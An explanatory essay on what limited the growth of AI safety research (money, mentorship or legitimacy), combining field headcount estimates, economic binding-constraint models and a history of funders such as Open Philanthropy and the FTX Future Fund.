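# What limited the growth of AI safety research: money, mentorship or legitimacy

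## How AI safety research grew, and the dispute over what held it back

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, particularly once they become more capable than the people who build and supervise them. Much of the work is technical. Researchers look for ways to make systems pursue the goals their designers intended (alignment), try to work out what trained models compute internally (interpretability), and test models for dangerous abilities before release. The rest, usually called AI governance, deals with laws, company rules and international agreements.

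AI ethics is a neighbouring field with a different history. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, an academic chapter on the donors and organisations behind AI safety, Campos and Schiff describe AI ethics as a movement concerned with discrimination, transparency and the distribution of power, which won a regular place in government strategy documents. AI safety overlaps with it on questions such as privacy and manipulation, but focuses mostly on severe or catastrophic harm, including human extinction. Some critics consider those risks speculative, and that reputation has affected the growth of AI safety.

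AI safety research was tiny for its first fifteen years, with perhaps thirty people working on it in 2015. By 2025 there were about 1,100, after the field had gained large donors, university centres and training fellowships. People who know the field well disagree about whether it had stayed small for lack of money, senior researchers able to train others, or standing among mainstream scientists.

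### Who built the field

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the oldest organisation in AI safety, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in July 2000. Its declared purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". According to Campos and Schiff, the staff turned to the dangers of such a machine in 2005, after realising that a superintelligence might do enormous damage. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its closest counterpart was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom opened at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to human survival, including AI.

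*Timeline of AI safety*, a public chronology of the field, closely links AI safety from 2000 to 2012 with transhumanism, a movement that welcomes using technology to remake human beings. It lists the investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as key funders. Campos and Schiff also record a common criticism that only a minority of the people at MIRI and FHI had a background in technical AI research. In those years, the field had few donors, few trained scientists and an odd reputation, any of which could explain why it stayed small.

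Effective altruism brought AI safety research more supporters. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011 for a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide where a donation or a career will do the most good. Many of its members came to rank AI among the world's most pressing problems, and the movement became a source of both recruits and donors.

Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new non-profit, held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought together AI researchers and people worried about AI, and led to an open letter. In 2016, AI safety became a focus area for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy soon became the field's largest funder, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Also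 in 2016, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, with Open Philanthropy's support.

AI companies have been part of the field almost from the start. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, who became the company's first investor. OpenAI followed in 2015, and former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021. All three companies employ safety teams and compete with universities and non-profits for the same people. The teams are small relative to the companies. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

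Fellowships that place newcomers with established researchers for a few months came late to the field; MATS, for example, began in 2021. Governments came later still, in 2023, when Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute. By then the field's founding organizations were winding down their research. FHI closed in April 2024, and MIRI gave up most of its technical research that year to focus on communications and policy.

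### How large the field is, and how anyone knows

The longest public series of headcounts comes from a tally published online in September 2025, measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs), each equal to one person's full-time work for a year. In 2022, the same compiler had estimated about 300 FTEs in technical AI safety and 100 in other work such as policy and advocacy. By the 2025 estimate, technical work had doubled to about 600 FTEs and other work had grown fivefold to about 500, raising the total from 400 to 1,100.

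Technical AI safety research grew slowly from 2010 until about 2020, then rapidly. The compiler's exponential fit shows growth of 21% a year in FTEs and 24% a year in organisations. Non-technical work grew roughly linearly, with some acceleration around 2023. By comparison, OpenAI alone grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025.

With the help of an AI search tool, the compiler listed 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations, then estimated the size of each from its team page, LinkedIn presence and published work. The compiler called each final figure an intuitive guess. This is a reasonable way to size a field with no register of its members, but it produces errors in both directions.

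The worst of these biases affects the early years, which matter most here. The compiler had no staff figures for earlier dates, so gave each organisation its 2025 headcount for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, which had 30 safety FTEs in 2025, is therefore also listed with 30 in 2010, the year it opened. The five technical entries that existed by 2015 add up to 56 FTEs, more than half of them DeepMind's. A reader who had been around at the time guessed that at most 30 people were then doing research on catastrophic risk from AI, and the compiler agreed that the 2015 figure was too high. Starting from 30 people in 2015, growth to the 620 technical FTEs on the 2025 list would be about 35% a year, well above the fitted 21%. Another bias probably makes growth look faster than it was, because a search in 2025 finds surviving organisations more easily than closed ones. Only three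 of the 70 technical entries had closed.

The current count is more likely too low than too high. It covers people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses academics who do the same work under another label. It also omits many Chinese groups, including some that use the label. The list gave CHAI 10 FTEs, but a CHAI staff member estimated 18. Another reader noticed that the 2025 list implied more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2022 version implied fewer than 50. From the pattern of upward revisions, the reader inferred that the true current total might also be higher than listed, by 50 to 100%. But part of the revision to the 2016 figure came from a change in method, because the 2022 version assumed that each organisation grew gradually from a single employee.

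In one tally of AI safety papers, five of the nine from 2019 were linked to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 from 2026. These organisations kept growing, but people outside them produced most of the new work.

There are also overcounts. The technical list included Apart Research, a non-profit research group, twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. The non-technical list included 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, although someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of its research concerned the risks of very powerful AI.

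A better census may be coming. In the spring of 2026 MATS paid a contractor to find every organisation in the field and estimate its headcount and annual spending, with a formal report to follow. The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* leave the totals for MATS to announce, but they explain why such totals are uncertain. One funder held senior or advisory roles at several of the organisations he had backed, and a careless count would include him each time. Counts also tend to miss contractors, and the author points out that nobody had counted him or her. A scholarship programme for young people working on global problems might spend 10 to 25% of its effort on AI, and it is unclear how many of its staff to include. The author expects such cases to become far more common as AI safety becomes an ordinary concern of organisations with wider aims.

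People in the field disagree about what counts as alignment research. In *PSA*, a forum post from June 2026, two people who work in AI safety argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent systems. The only exceptions they could name were the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, a newly announced group called Sequent and some scattered individuals. They wrote that most of their colleagues were evaluating models, assessing risks, working on policy or studying how current systems go wrong. One commenter replied that research on supervising and understanding today's models is also alignment work, and estimated that a few hundred people do it. Under the narrower definition, most of the growth since 2020 was in other subjects, and whatever once limited alignment research may still be limiting it.

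None of these corrections changes the broad outline. The field had at most a few dozen people in 2015 and at least a thousand in 2025. The annual growth rate is much less certain, and the series cannot show in which year growth began to speed up, because it counts all of an organisation's current staff from the day it was founded.

### Three explanations

The first explanation is that capable people were willing to do this research well before 2015, but nobody would pay them. The second is that newcomers needed a senior researcher to set a direction and correct mistakes, and the few such mentors could not have trained many more people however much they were paid. The third is that the field lacked legitimacy, so scientists with careers to protect, and the students who depended on them, stayed away from a subject their colleagues took for science fiction.

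Each is a claim about the binding constraint, the input whose increase would have raised growth at the time, while more of the others would have added little. The claims differ on how much earlier donors could have achieved. If money was the limit, a donor willing to pay for salaries and fellowships in 2005 could have made the field much larger years sooner, and the lack of one was a real loss. If mentors or legitimacy were the limit, most of the same money would have gone unspent, or to people who could not use it well, until the field gained experienced researchers or scientific respectability.

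The question has practical importance again because the amount of money available is about to change. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that a further $40 billion a year depended on the stock-market listings of two AI companies. That would be about $36 million a year for each of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, noted that Anthropic had listed by late November. Chen counts employees of the AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation among the field's funders, and suspects that much of the wealth of older donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz also depends on AI, so a crash in the industry could take away a large part of the money. Funders who believe that money is the limit will want to spend fast, while those who believe the limit is mentorship will want to know who will supervise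 the people they fund.

Among people who run AI safety organisations, the second view currently prevails. Attendees at an invitation-only summit on existential risk in early 2026 wrote memos for one another, and the organisers' summary reported broad agreement that talent, not funding, was the binding constraint. One critic objected that the organisers had picked attendees who already thought alike. A more basic problem with applying this conclusion to the past is that the constraint may well have changed. The field now has a billionaire-backed grantmaker, well-known professors and government institutes, none of which it had in 2005.

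The order of events doesn't settle the matter either. Bostrom's book, the Puerto Rico letter, Open Philanthropy's decision and Russell's centre all date from 2014 to 2016, so money, senior scientists and respectability reached the field at nearly the same time. Headcount rose steeply only about five years later. The delay may reflect the time it takes to train researchers. OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022 may also partly explain it, because these systems gave safety researchers capable models to experiment on and gave everyone else a reason to care. Telling the explanations apart requires cases in which one input changed while the others stayed roughly the same.

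## What it means for one input to limit a field's growth

Imagine a research field with $6 million a year to spend on posts for newcomers. A post costs $150,000, so the money pays for 40. Eight senior researchers, whose universities pay their own salaries, can each supervise three newcomers, which gives the field a mentorship capacity of 24. Sixty people would take a post if someone offered them one. If every newcomer needs both a salary and a supervisor, and neither can make up for the other, the smallest of the three figures sets the number of researchers the field can add:

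researchers = min(posts money can pay for, places mentors can supervise, people willing to enter) = min(40, 24, 60) = 24

The field has 24 researchers, not counting the mentors, and spends $3.6 million of its $6 million on them. The other $2.4 million is unspent. Another $1.5 million would fund ten more posts, but they would stay empty because nobody could supervise new researchers. One more mentor would add three researchers.

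Economists call the gain from one more unit of an input its shadow price. In AI safety research, a mentor has a shadow price of three researchers and money has a shadow price of zero, so mentors are the binding constraint. *Constraints and Slackness Reasoning Exercises*, an online tutorial, illustrates the idea with aspirin. Making one mole of aspirin takes one mole each of salicylic acid and acetic anhydride. A chemist with one mole of the acid and two of the anhydride cannot make more aspirin by adding a third mole of anhydride.

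A shadow price can change quickly. With 14 mentors, the field would have mentoring places for 42 researchers but money for only 40. A fifteenth mentor would then add no researchers, while another $150,000 would add one. Two people could therefore correctly blame different shortages, one of mentors and one of money, in the same field a few years apart.

Two inputs can also limit growth at the same time. Suppose the budget were only $3.6 million, enough for exactly the 24 people the eight mentors can supervise. Neither more money nor another mentor would add anyone alone, but another mentor and $450,000 together would add three researchers, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two was the limit. A software engineer commenting on the tutorial described the same problem in pairs of computer systems that pass work back and forth, where enlarging either one only makes the other look like the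 bottleneck.

The formula has no term for legitimacy because legitimacy can't be counted in units. It affects growth by changing the supply of the other inputs. A field with a poor reputation would seem to its members to be short of applicants, mentors or money, and an observer would have to find out why these were missing to tell whether reputation was the cause.

### When one input can replace another

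Fixed proportions are too strict for most real fields. Donors can pay for courses, or for assistants who free a mentor's time, and some newcomers manage alone. Economists often describe partial replacement with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. With P for the posts that money can pay for and L for the places that mentors can supervise, a simple version is:

researchers = (½P^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ)

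The elasticity measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. At zero, the formula turns back into the minimum of the two. At infinity it becomes their plain average, and a paid post is a perfect substitute for a supervised place. The equal weights are a choice made for simplicity. Putting in the invented field's 40 posts and 24 places gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Researchers now | Gain from another $1.5 million | Gain from one more mentor |
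|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 24 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 31 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Infinite | 32 | 5 | 1.5 |

Extra money has some value even when it can substitute only modestly for mentors. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, another $1.5 million adds slightly more than another mentor. But $1.5 million is a large sum to compare with one person, and a fair comparison has to account for cost.

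80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good, takes cost into account in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). It counts a cause as constrained by a type of talent if adding a paid worker with that talent would produce much more progress than adding money equal to the worker's salary. Suppose a mentor costs $300,000 a year. At an elasticity of 0.5, the mentor adds 2.2 researchers, while spending the same $300,000 on posts adds about 0.5. By this definition the field is still short of mentors, although more money would help too.

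Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI safety, and people in the field disagree about it. *How to turn money into AI safety?*, a forum post, argued that the field lacked training, research groups and the capacity to vet applicants more than it lacked talented people. One commenter objected that nobody understood the problem well enough to write a textbook or to divide the work among many new people. Another thought this was a reason to pay many people to explore different directions at once, since they would need no textbook or particular supervisor, and a standard supervisor might even narrow the search. A further reply accepted this on a small scale, but predicted that with large sums people would learn to look good to whoever awarded the grants, which would limit how far money could replace mentors.

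### This year and over ten years

Money can also produce mentors, after a delay. Suppose that $1.5 million spent on advanced training yields one additional mentor six years later. The invented field could pay for this now from its idle $2.4 million. The spending would add three researchers, but only after six years. Money would therefore raise headcount over ten years but not this year, without any change in the field's circumstances.

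80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* warns that organisations usually describe what limits them over the next year or so, whereas someone deciding what skills to learn needs to know what will be scarce over the next 5 to 20 years. It also describes how an increase in money can lead to a shortage of people. From 2014, large funders such as Open Philanthropy entered several of the areas 80,000 Hours recommends, and demand for certain staff rose faster than the number of people able to do the work. If those funders had arrived earlier, the shortage might have begun and ended earlier too.

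Hiring also takes up existing staff's time. *How to turn money into AI safety?* pointed out that a new employee without a track record needs supervision from someone the organisation already trusts, which limits how fast it can expand. It concluded that organisations that wanted to grow later had to start growing straight away.

A donor who started in 2005 would have had ten years before the field expanded in 2015. Even if money could not have hired many more researchers in a single year such as 2008, a decade of funding might still have worked, depending on how quickly newcomers become mentors and how large a head start the money would have bought.

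### How economists look for the constraint

Development economists face a similar problem when they advise poor countries, most of which have many things wrong with them at once. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, advised governments to begin with whatever most holds back growth instead of working through long lists of reforms. In their model, every distortion in the economy has a multiplier, the direct gain in welfare from reducing it slightly. The multiplier falls to zero when the distortion no longer binds. Governments cannot observe these multipliers, so the three economists looked for indirect evidence.

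Hausmann and colleagues compared Brazil with El Salvador. Both countries saved and invested little and had grown slowly despite major reforms, but only in Brazil were savings scarce relative to demand. Among 16 Latin American countries in October 2001, Brazil had the highest real lending rates because borrowers were competing for scarce savings. El Salvador had the lowest, and its banks were lending abroad because they had more cash than local borrowers wanted. When Salvadorans working overseas sent home much more money, domestic savings fell by almost the same amount and investment did not rise. They concluded that El Salvador lacked profitable new things to invest in.

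To tell whether a lack of mentors limited the growth of AI safety, we need to know whether people would have given up a lot for another mentor, and whether the field grew when one appeared. A small supply of something does not by itself show that it is the limit. AI safety had very few mentors in 2010, but it also had very little of everything else.

Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, turned the approach into a more systematic method. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, set out its four tests and applied them to workers' skills. If an input is the binding constraint:

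- its price, or shadow price, should be high;
- growth should pick up when the supply increases;
- people should be trying to work around the shortage;
- activities that need little of the input should do better than activities that need a lot.

In *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, Hahn quotes Hausmann's example of the last test. Camels thrive in the Sahara and hippopotamuses do not, which suggests that animals there are short of water.

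Santos and Hani also show how the tests can mislead. Thailand's workforce became better educated and its economy grew rapidly, as one would expect if education had been the limit. But Japanese companies were building factories in Thailand at the same time, and the boom might not have happened without them. In Ghana, schooling rose even more while income per person stagnated, which is evidence against education being the main constraint there. Such comparisons are also harder because better schools can take one or two decades to change the workforce.

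### The same signs in a research field

Salaries are the closest thing a research field has to a market price. If money is plentiful and good researchers are scarce, employers should bid up their pay. In *On the concept of talent constrained organizations*, Naik (2014) asked why organisations that claimed they would give up large donations for an outstanding employee did not simply offer that person the money. One answer was that unequal pay damages morale. MIRI's chief executive at the time replied that this mattered a great deal in practice, and admitted to having repeatedly resisted higher salaries, in two cases wrongly. Raising everyone's pay is expensive. In an example from 80,000 Hours, an employer with ten equally paid staff raises all salaries by 10% to attract an eleventh, who then costs about twice the old salary. Pay can therefore stay flat despite a severe shortage of people.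 It may also rise for reasons unrelated to the field's own money, since AI companies compete for the same researchers.

In 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours asked leaders of effective altruism organisations how much in donations they would give up to keep a recent employee. The typical answer was several hundred thousand dollars for a junior employee and millions for a senior one. The follow-up, *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*, explained why these figures were a poor guide to the value of hiring more people. Each organisation had already found, trained and come to trust its employee, and would have to do all of that again for the next one. A leader might also name a huge sum because the organisation had no good use for more donations.

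In the invented field, unspent funds are better evidence that money is not the limit. A real funder, however, may have money left over because it lacks the staff to assess applications. *How to turn money into AI safety?* described grantmakers who could not examine uncredentialed applicants closely enough to fund them. Those applicants were short of money while donors had plenty, because grantmaking capacity was missing. Funders may also hold money back because they doubt that the research can succeed, as 80,000 Hours reported of some potential AI safety donors in 2015. A fully spent budget does not show that money was scarce either, because an organisation can always spend what is left on equipment or a nicer office.

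Rejections are even harder to interpret. *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* describes about 25 applications for jobs connected with effective altruism. Every vacancy attracted hundreds of candidates, and one attracted more than 1,200. An employer might reject candidates because it has too little money, too few supervisors or too few strong applicants. Offering to pay one more salary would help to separate these cases. An employer short of money would hire the next person on its list, one short of supervisors would refuse even an excellent candidate, and one short of strong applicants would leave the post empty even if a supervisor was free. According to the 80,000 Hours follow-up, small organisations often lack supervisors, can absorb only a few new people a year and turn away many reasonable candidates.

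Employers may also be unable to recognise good applicants. In the discussion of Naik's question, MIRI's chief executive mentioned having been hired without executive experience. Nate Soares had joined MIRI with no research publications, only a few months after learning the relevant logic. Both had turned out to be good for the institute. The chief executive thought that other good candidates probably existed, but did not know how to recognise them.

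Unfilled senior posts are the usual evidence for a shortage of people. *Talent vs. funding constraints* compares two imaginary organisations with ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has spent a year failing to find anyone suitable. The other has less than $1 million and cannot afford the suitable people who have approached it. A real organisation in the first position might be offering too little pay, looking for someone who does not exist, or offering a job that suitable people do not want. A commenter on Naik's post asked whether the mathematician Terence Tao would leave his professorship to work for MIRI at $10 million a year. Someone replied that researchers needed a real interest in the problem, and that they knew of no star mathematician who wanted to do the work but would only do it for a high salary. If that was generally true in 2014, higher pay would not have filled the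 posts, but greater scientific interest in the subject might have.

Workarounds can suggest which input is scarce. Around 2012, according to 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, its staff earned about £15,000 a year. People who accept very low pay are working around a lack of money. In a field short of mentors, people would instead set up reading groups, online courses and fellowships that share each mentor among several newcomers. Such efforts don't prove there is a shortage, though. Santos and Hani found that 74% of firms in Ecuador gave their workers formal training, the third-highest share in the world, yet fewer than 5% called a poorly educated workforce a major obstacle.

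When one input limits a research field, projects that need little of it should fare best. Theoretical work needs only a salary and a desk, so it should survive a shortage of money better than large experiments do. Early AI safety research emphasized philosophy and mathematics, which fits that pattern. But researchers also had no highly capable models to experiment on, so they might have done much the same work with more money.

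This evidence comes mainly from organisations that already exist. Hahn reports Rodrik's warning that asking successful firms about their problems can mislead economists, because those firms have coped with the main shortage. Hahn doubts that they would overlook it, since firms that have adapted to a shortage presumably still worry about it, and proposes separating what limits existing firms from what prevents new ones. The distinction matters for interpreting the agreement among invited leaders in early 2026 that AI safety was short of talent. Most of them ran organisations that had found funders, and people who had given up because nobody would pay them were unlikely to be included.

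The most direct test of whether an input limits a field's growth is to see what happens when the supply of that input rises. For AI safety, this is also the hardest test to carry out, because the main inputs all increased together in the mid-2010s. The result can depend on the period measured, since a grant that produced few researchers within two years might have produced many within ten.

### Headcount and useful research

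The limiting input also depends on whether growth means more people or more useful research. Suppose the invented field drops its rule that every newcomer must have a mentor, and hires 40 people, 24 with mentors and 16 without. Money now limits headcount, because another $150,000 would add a person. But a shortage of mentors still limits useful research if the 16 people without them discover little.

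Useful research may also depend on ideas that neither money nor mentors can reliably supply. 80,000 Hours lists "insights" as a separate bottleneck, and named researchers who could do field-defining work as one of the greatest needs in AI. A field without good ideas might resemble El Salvador's economy, where banks had money to lend but few promising projects to fund.

Differences between researchers widen the gap between the two measures. In 2015, 80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two professors named figures in the millions. If AI safety researchers differ as much, one exceptional recruit could be worth more than a dozen ordinary ones, although adding the dozen would raise the headcount by twelve times as much.

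## Money: who gave, how much, and whether it could be spent

The case that money limited the field's growth starts with how small the early budgets were. In 2015, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short review of the field, listed five organisations. MIRI had raised $1,237,557 in 2014, and FHI's 2013 budget was about £700,000 (roughly $1 million). The other three were too new to have figures. MIRI had raised slightly more in 2013, but only because of a single gift of about $525,000, some 40% of its income that year. An institute that relies so heavily on one gift can't safely promise anyone a job for the next few years.

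Together the two budgets came to about $2.2 million, or less than $75,000 for each of the roughly 30 people then in the field, to cover pay, rent, travel and everything else. The average is rough, because FHI also studied other risks and DeepMind paid its own staff. In the decade before, few large donors had taken an interest, and small donors supplied much of the Singularity Institute's income. The institute still ran a visiting fellows programme on that income, and at least two of the fellows later worked on AI safety full time.

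Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, spent several months talking to people in the field. In a 2016 post also called *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he judged that some of the existing groups had substantial room for more funding.

The best objection is that rich donors knew about the field and chose not to fund it. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of, talked to the Singularity Institute in February 2011, the year Moskovitz and Tuna started their foundation. Karnofsky reviewed the institute unfavorably in 2012, then discussed strategy with its staff in 2013 and 2014. The field's future main donor therefore followed it for about four years before giving anything substantial.

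Open Philanthropy explained that it delayed partly because its staff, who already knew the arguments about AI risk, first wanted to find out why mainstream computer scientists had given those arguments so little attention. Karnofsky had long doubted that anyone could do useful work so far ahead of the technology, and changed his mind partly because of further conversations about specific technical problems. Money was short partly because the subject had little standing and few well-defined problems. This weakens the case that money limited the field's growth but doesn't refute it, since a less cautious donor could have paid for more people anyway.

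### Giving since 2015

The table shows Open Philanthropy's awards for AI safety in the years with usable totals. The figures up to 2022 come from compilations of its public grants. The later figures come from Open Philanthropy, which uses a broader category.

| Year | Awarded | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million | Technical AI safety |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | Technical AI safety |
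| 2017 | $43.2 million | Technical AI safety, including $30 million to OpenAI |
| 2021 | $81.7 million | Technical AI safety |
| 2022 | about $73 million | AI safety, from a separate count |
| 2024 | $168 million | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | $351 million | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | Technical safety, security and field-building |

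A few grants account for most of the early totals. In 2016, $5.6 million for Russell's centre at Berkeley and $500,000 for MIRI made up nearly all of the funding. For 2017, Open Philanthropy's own grant pages confirm $35.7 million of the $43.2 million total. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) records $30 million, paid at $10 million a year for three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2017)* (2017) records $3.75 million, also over three years, and *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) records $1,995,425.

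The sevenfold jump in 2017 is therefore misleading. The OpenAI grant was general support, which the company could spend as it liked, and Open Philanthropy described it as the start of a partnership. Without that grant, the 2017 total is $13.2 million, twice that of 2016. Award totals also include money to be spent in later years. Counting only the first year of the OpenAI and MIRI grants reduces the 2017 total to about $21 million, and the Centre for Effective Altruism put the whole field's spending that year at about $9 million.

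Such uneven awards make trends hard to identify. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 analysis of 107 grants, fitted a straight line to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021. The line rose by about $9 million a year but explained only 42% of the variation. Extended to 2025, the line predicts $105 million. The funder now reports more than three times that amount for 2025, although its figure covers more kinds of work.

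*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, from October 2024, found only $28 million of technical grants for that year in the public database, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Excluding evaluations, it found that funding fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023, and it projected $11 million for 2024. The funder's later total for 2024 was $168 million, six times the $28 million. Both totals can be right, because the earlier one left out policy grants, relied mostly on grant titles and stopped before the year ended, while the later one includes security and field-building. Researchers who wanted grants for work other than evaluations may still have found very little money available in 2024.

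### Why headcount rose later than money

Open Philanthropy's money began to arrive in 2016 and 2017, but headcount rose steeply only after about 2020, partly because training takes years. In 2018 Open Philanthropy began funding classes of PhD students in AI, and its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists about $7.5 million for the four classes from 2019 to 2022. A student who needed five years from 2018 to finish would have been ready for an independent post in 2023.

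A delay of this length fits the view that money was the limit, provided that money had to be spent on training people first. It fits the mentorship view equally well, because the first people trained would then have had to supervise everyone else. The delay is mainly evidence against the idea that dozens of fully trained researchers were waiting for funding in 2015, because headcount should then have jumped within a year or two. Even this inference is shaky, since a jump in 2016 or 2017 could easily not show up in the headcount series.

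Money per person is more informative. In 2022, Open Philanthropy and three smaller funders awarded a little over $100 million to a field of about 400 FTEs, or about $250,000 per FTE. For 2025, the figures in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a public list of the field's donors, add up to roughly $550 million, with some double counting. That is about $500,000 for each of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count, nearly seven times the average before 2015.

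By 2022 people were probably scarcer relative to money than they had been in 2014. If money had stayed the only scarce input, extra money should have gone mostly on hiring more people, and the average per person should have stayed close to the cost of employing one. Part of the rise in that average went into higher salaries to compete with AI companies, and a shortage of suitable people would push up pay in this way. The average also rose because experiments on large models need expensive computing, multi-year grants pay for people not yet hired, and inflation added a little.

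### Too few people to give the money away

When Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016, Karnofsky described a shortage of grantmaking capacity. He saw few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning ones his staff could investigate and recommend without much work, and was unsure they would find any very large ones that year. Senior staff time was scarcer than money, so by default he preferred causes that needed less staff time, but he thought AI was important enough to justify an exception.

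These remarks are weaker evidence that AI safety did not need money in 2016 than people often take them to be, because Karnofsky wrote in the same post that some groups had room for more funding. He was complaining about the work each grant would require from his own staff. He expected to have to create many of the opportunities himself, through academic centres, calls for proposals, workshops and fellowships. A donor who did this work in 2010 might have found just as few finished proposals and still have enlarged the field by 2016.

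Some effective altruists later called their whole movement "vetting-constrained", meaning it had too few grantmakers able to tell which projects were good. An overworked grantmaker will choose people they already know and prefer large grants, since a $2 million application does not take a hundred times as long to assess as one for $20,000. Grant sizes fit this account. By 2023 the median AI safety grant from Open Philanthropy was $265,000. At the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to individuals and new projects, the median across all its causes was $23,000.

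MIRI's grants show why assessment was difficult. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI in 2016 despite strong reservations, but limited the grant to $500,000 because it was unconvinced by MIRI's approach to the research, not because it was short of money. Few people outside MIRI could judge this kind of mathematics, so additional junior grantmakers would not have resolved the funder's doubts. The 2017 renewal was worth two and a half times as much a year.

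This is the main weakness of the vetting argument. If good grantmakers need a senior researcher's judgement, the shortage of grantmakers is partly a shortage of senior researchers, and each researcher who becomes a grantmaker leaves research. Where a good administrator can do the job, a funder can simply hire one. Open Philanthropy reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that its staff had more than doubled in two years to about 110, while its annual giving across all causes nearly doubled to more than $750 million.

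The pressure has grown since. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates what each funder will give for AI safety in 2026 and how many staff it has for the purpose. Dividing one by the other gives a rough measure of how thinly their attention is spread:

| Funder | Expected giving, 2026 | Staff (FTE) | Per staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 70 | $14 million |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors | $350 million | 13 | $27 million |
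| OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | $250 million | 2 | $125 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $100 million | 8 | $13 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), funded by Tallinn | $30 million | 8 | $4 million |
| Manifund, an open online platform | $6 million | 1 | $6 million |

In 2025 Manifund made 234 grants totalling about $6 million, while Coefficient Giving made 226 totalling about $400 million. Manifund handles so many small grants by letting selected individuals, called regrantors, award money on their own judgement. The SFF and a new fund, Lightcone Commons, share a structured procedure for evaluating applications, which Lightcone Commons is trying to make quicker. Economists would see these workarounds as a sign that grantmakers' time is scarce.

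Funders can also spend less time on each decision. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. The organisation took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Grantmaking capacity is therefore easier to expand than it seemed in 2016, though faster decisions probably mean more mistakes.

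### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund was the closest thing to a change in money alone. It drew on the fortune behind FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. The fund opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when the exchange went bankrupt.

By August the fund had awarded an estimated $32 million for AI safety, including $18.7 million in named grants. Redwood Research, a technical lab, received $6.6 million, and Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, received $5 million. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, got $1.5 million for alignment theory. Smaller sums went to a summer course for students and a survey of AI researchers' forecasts. The fund was new and wanted to spend quickly, but it seems to have accepted only about 4% of applications.

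After the bankruptcy, many organisations had to return grants they had received after 11 August. The better-known ones found other donors. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $5.3 million in 2023, and the SFF's first round that year put about $13 million into AI safety, nearly twice its total for 2022, including grants to Redwood and Ought. These grants did not fill the gap, because Open Philanthropy's grants for technical work other than evaluations fell by $19 million between 2022 and 2023.

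The field grew anyway, from about 400 FTEs in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, but other conditions changed too. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Interest in AI rose widely, companies hired, and within a year governments had begun to pay for safety work. The growth therefore doesn't rule out money as the limit, since the field might have grown faster if the Future Fund had survived.

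Small projects probably suffered most. They depended on funders such as the LTFF, which granted about $10 million in 2022, roughly half of it for AI safety. By 2026, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put the fund's payouts at about $3 million, noting that they had once been higher and that the fund was in transition. It is hard to know how many good projects went unfunded in between, because grants databases don't record someone who fails to get $20,000 and takes an ordinary job.

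### Interpretability and company money

Interpretability seems to have grown with hardly any philanthropic money. A keyword count of papers on its main methods rises from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, while grants specifically for interpretability come to only about $1 million. If money had limited growth, this part of the field should have stayed small.

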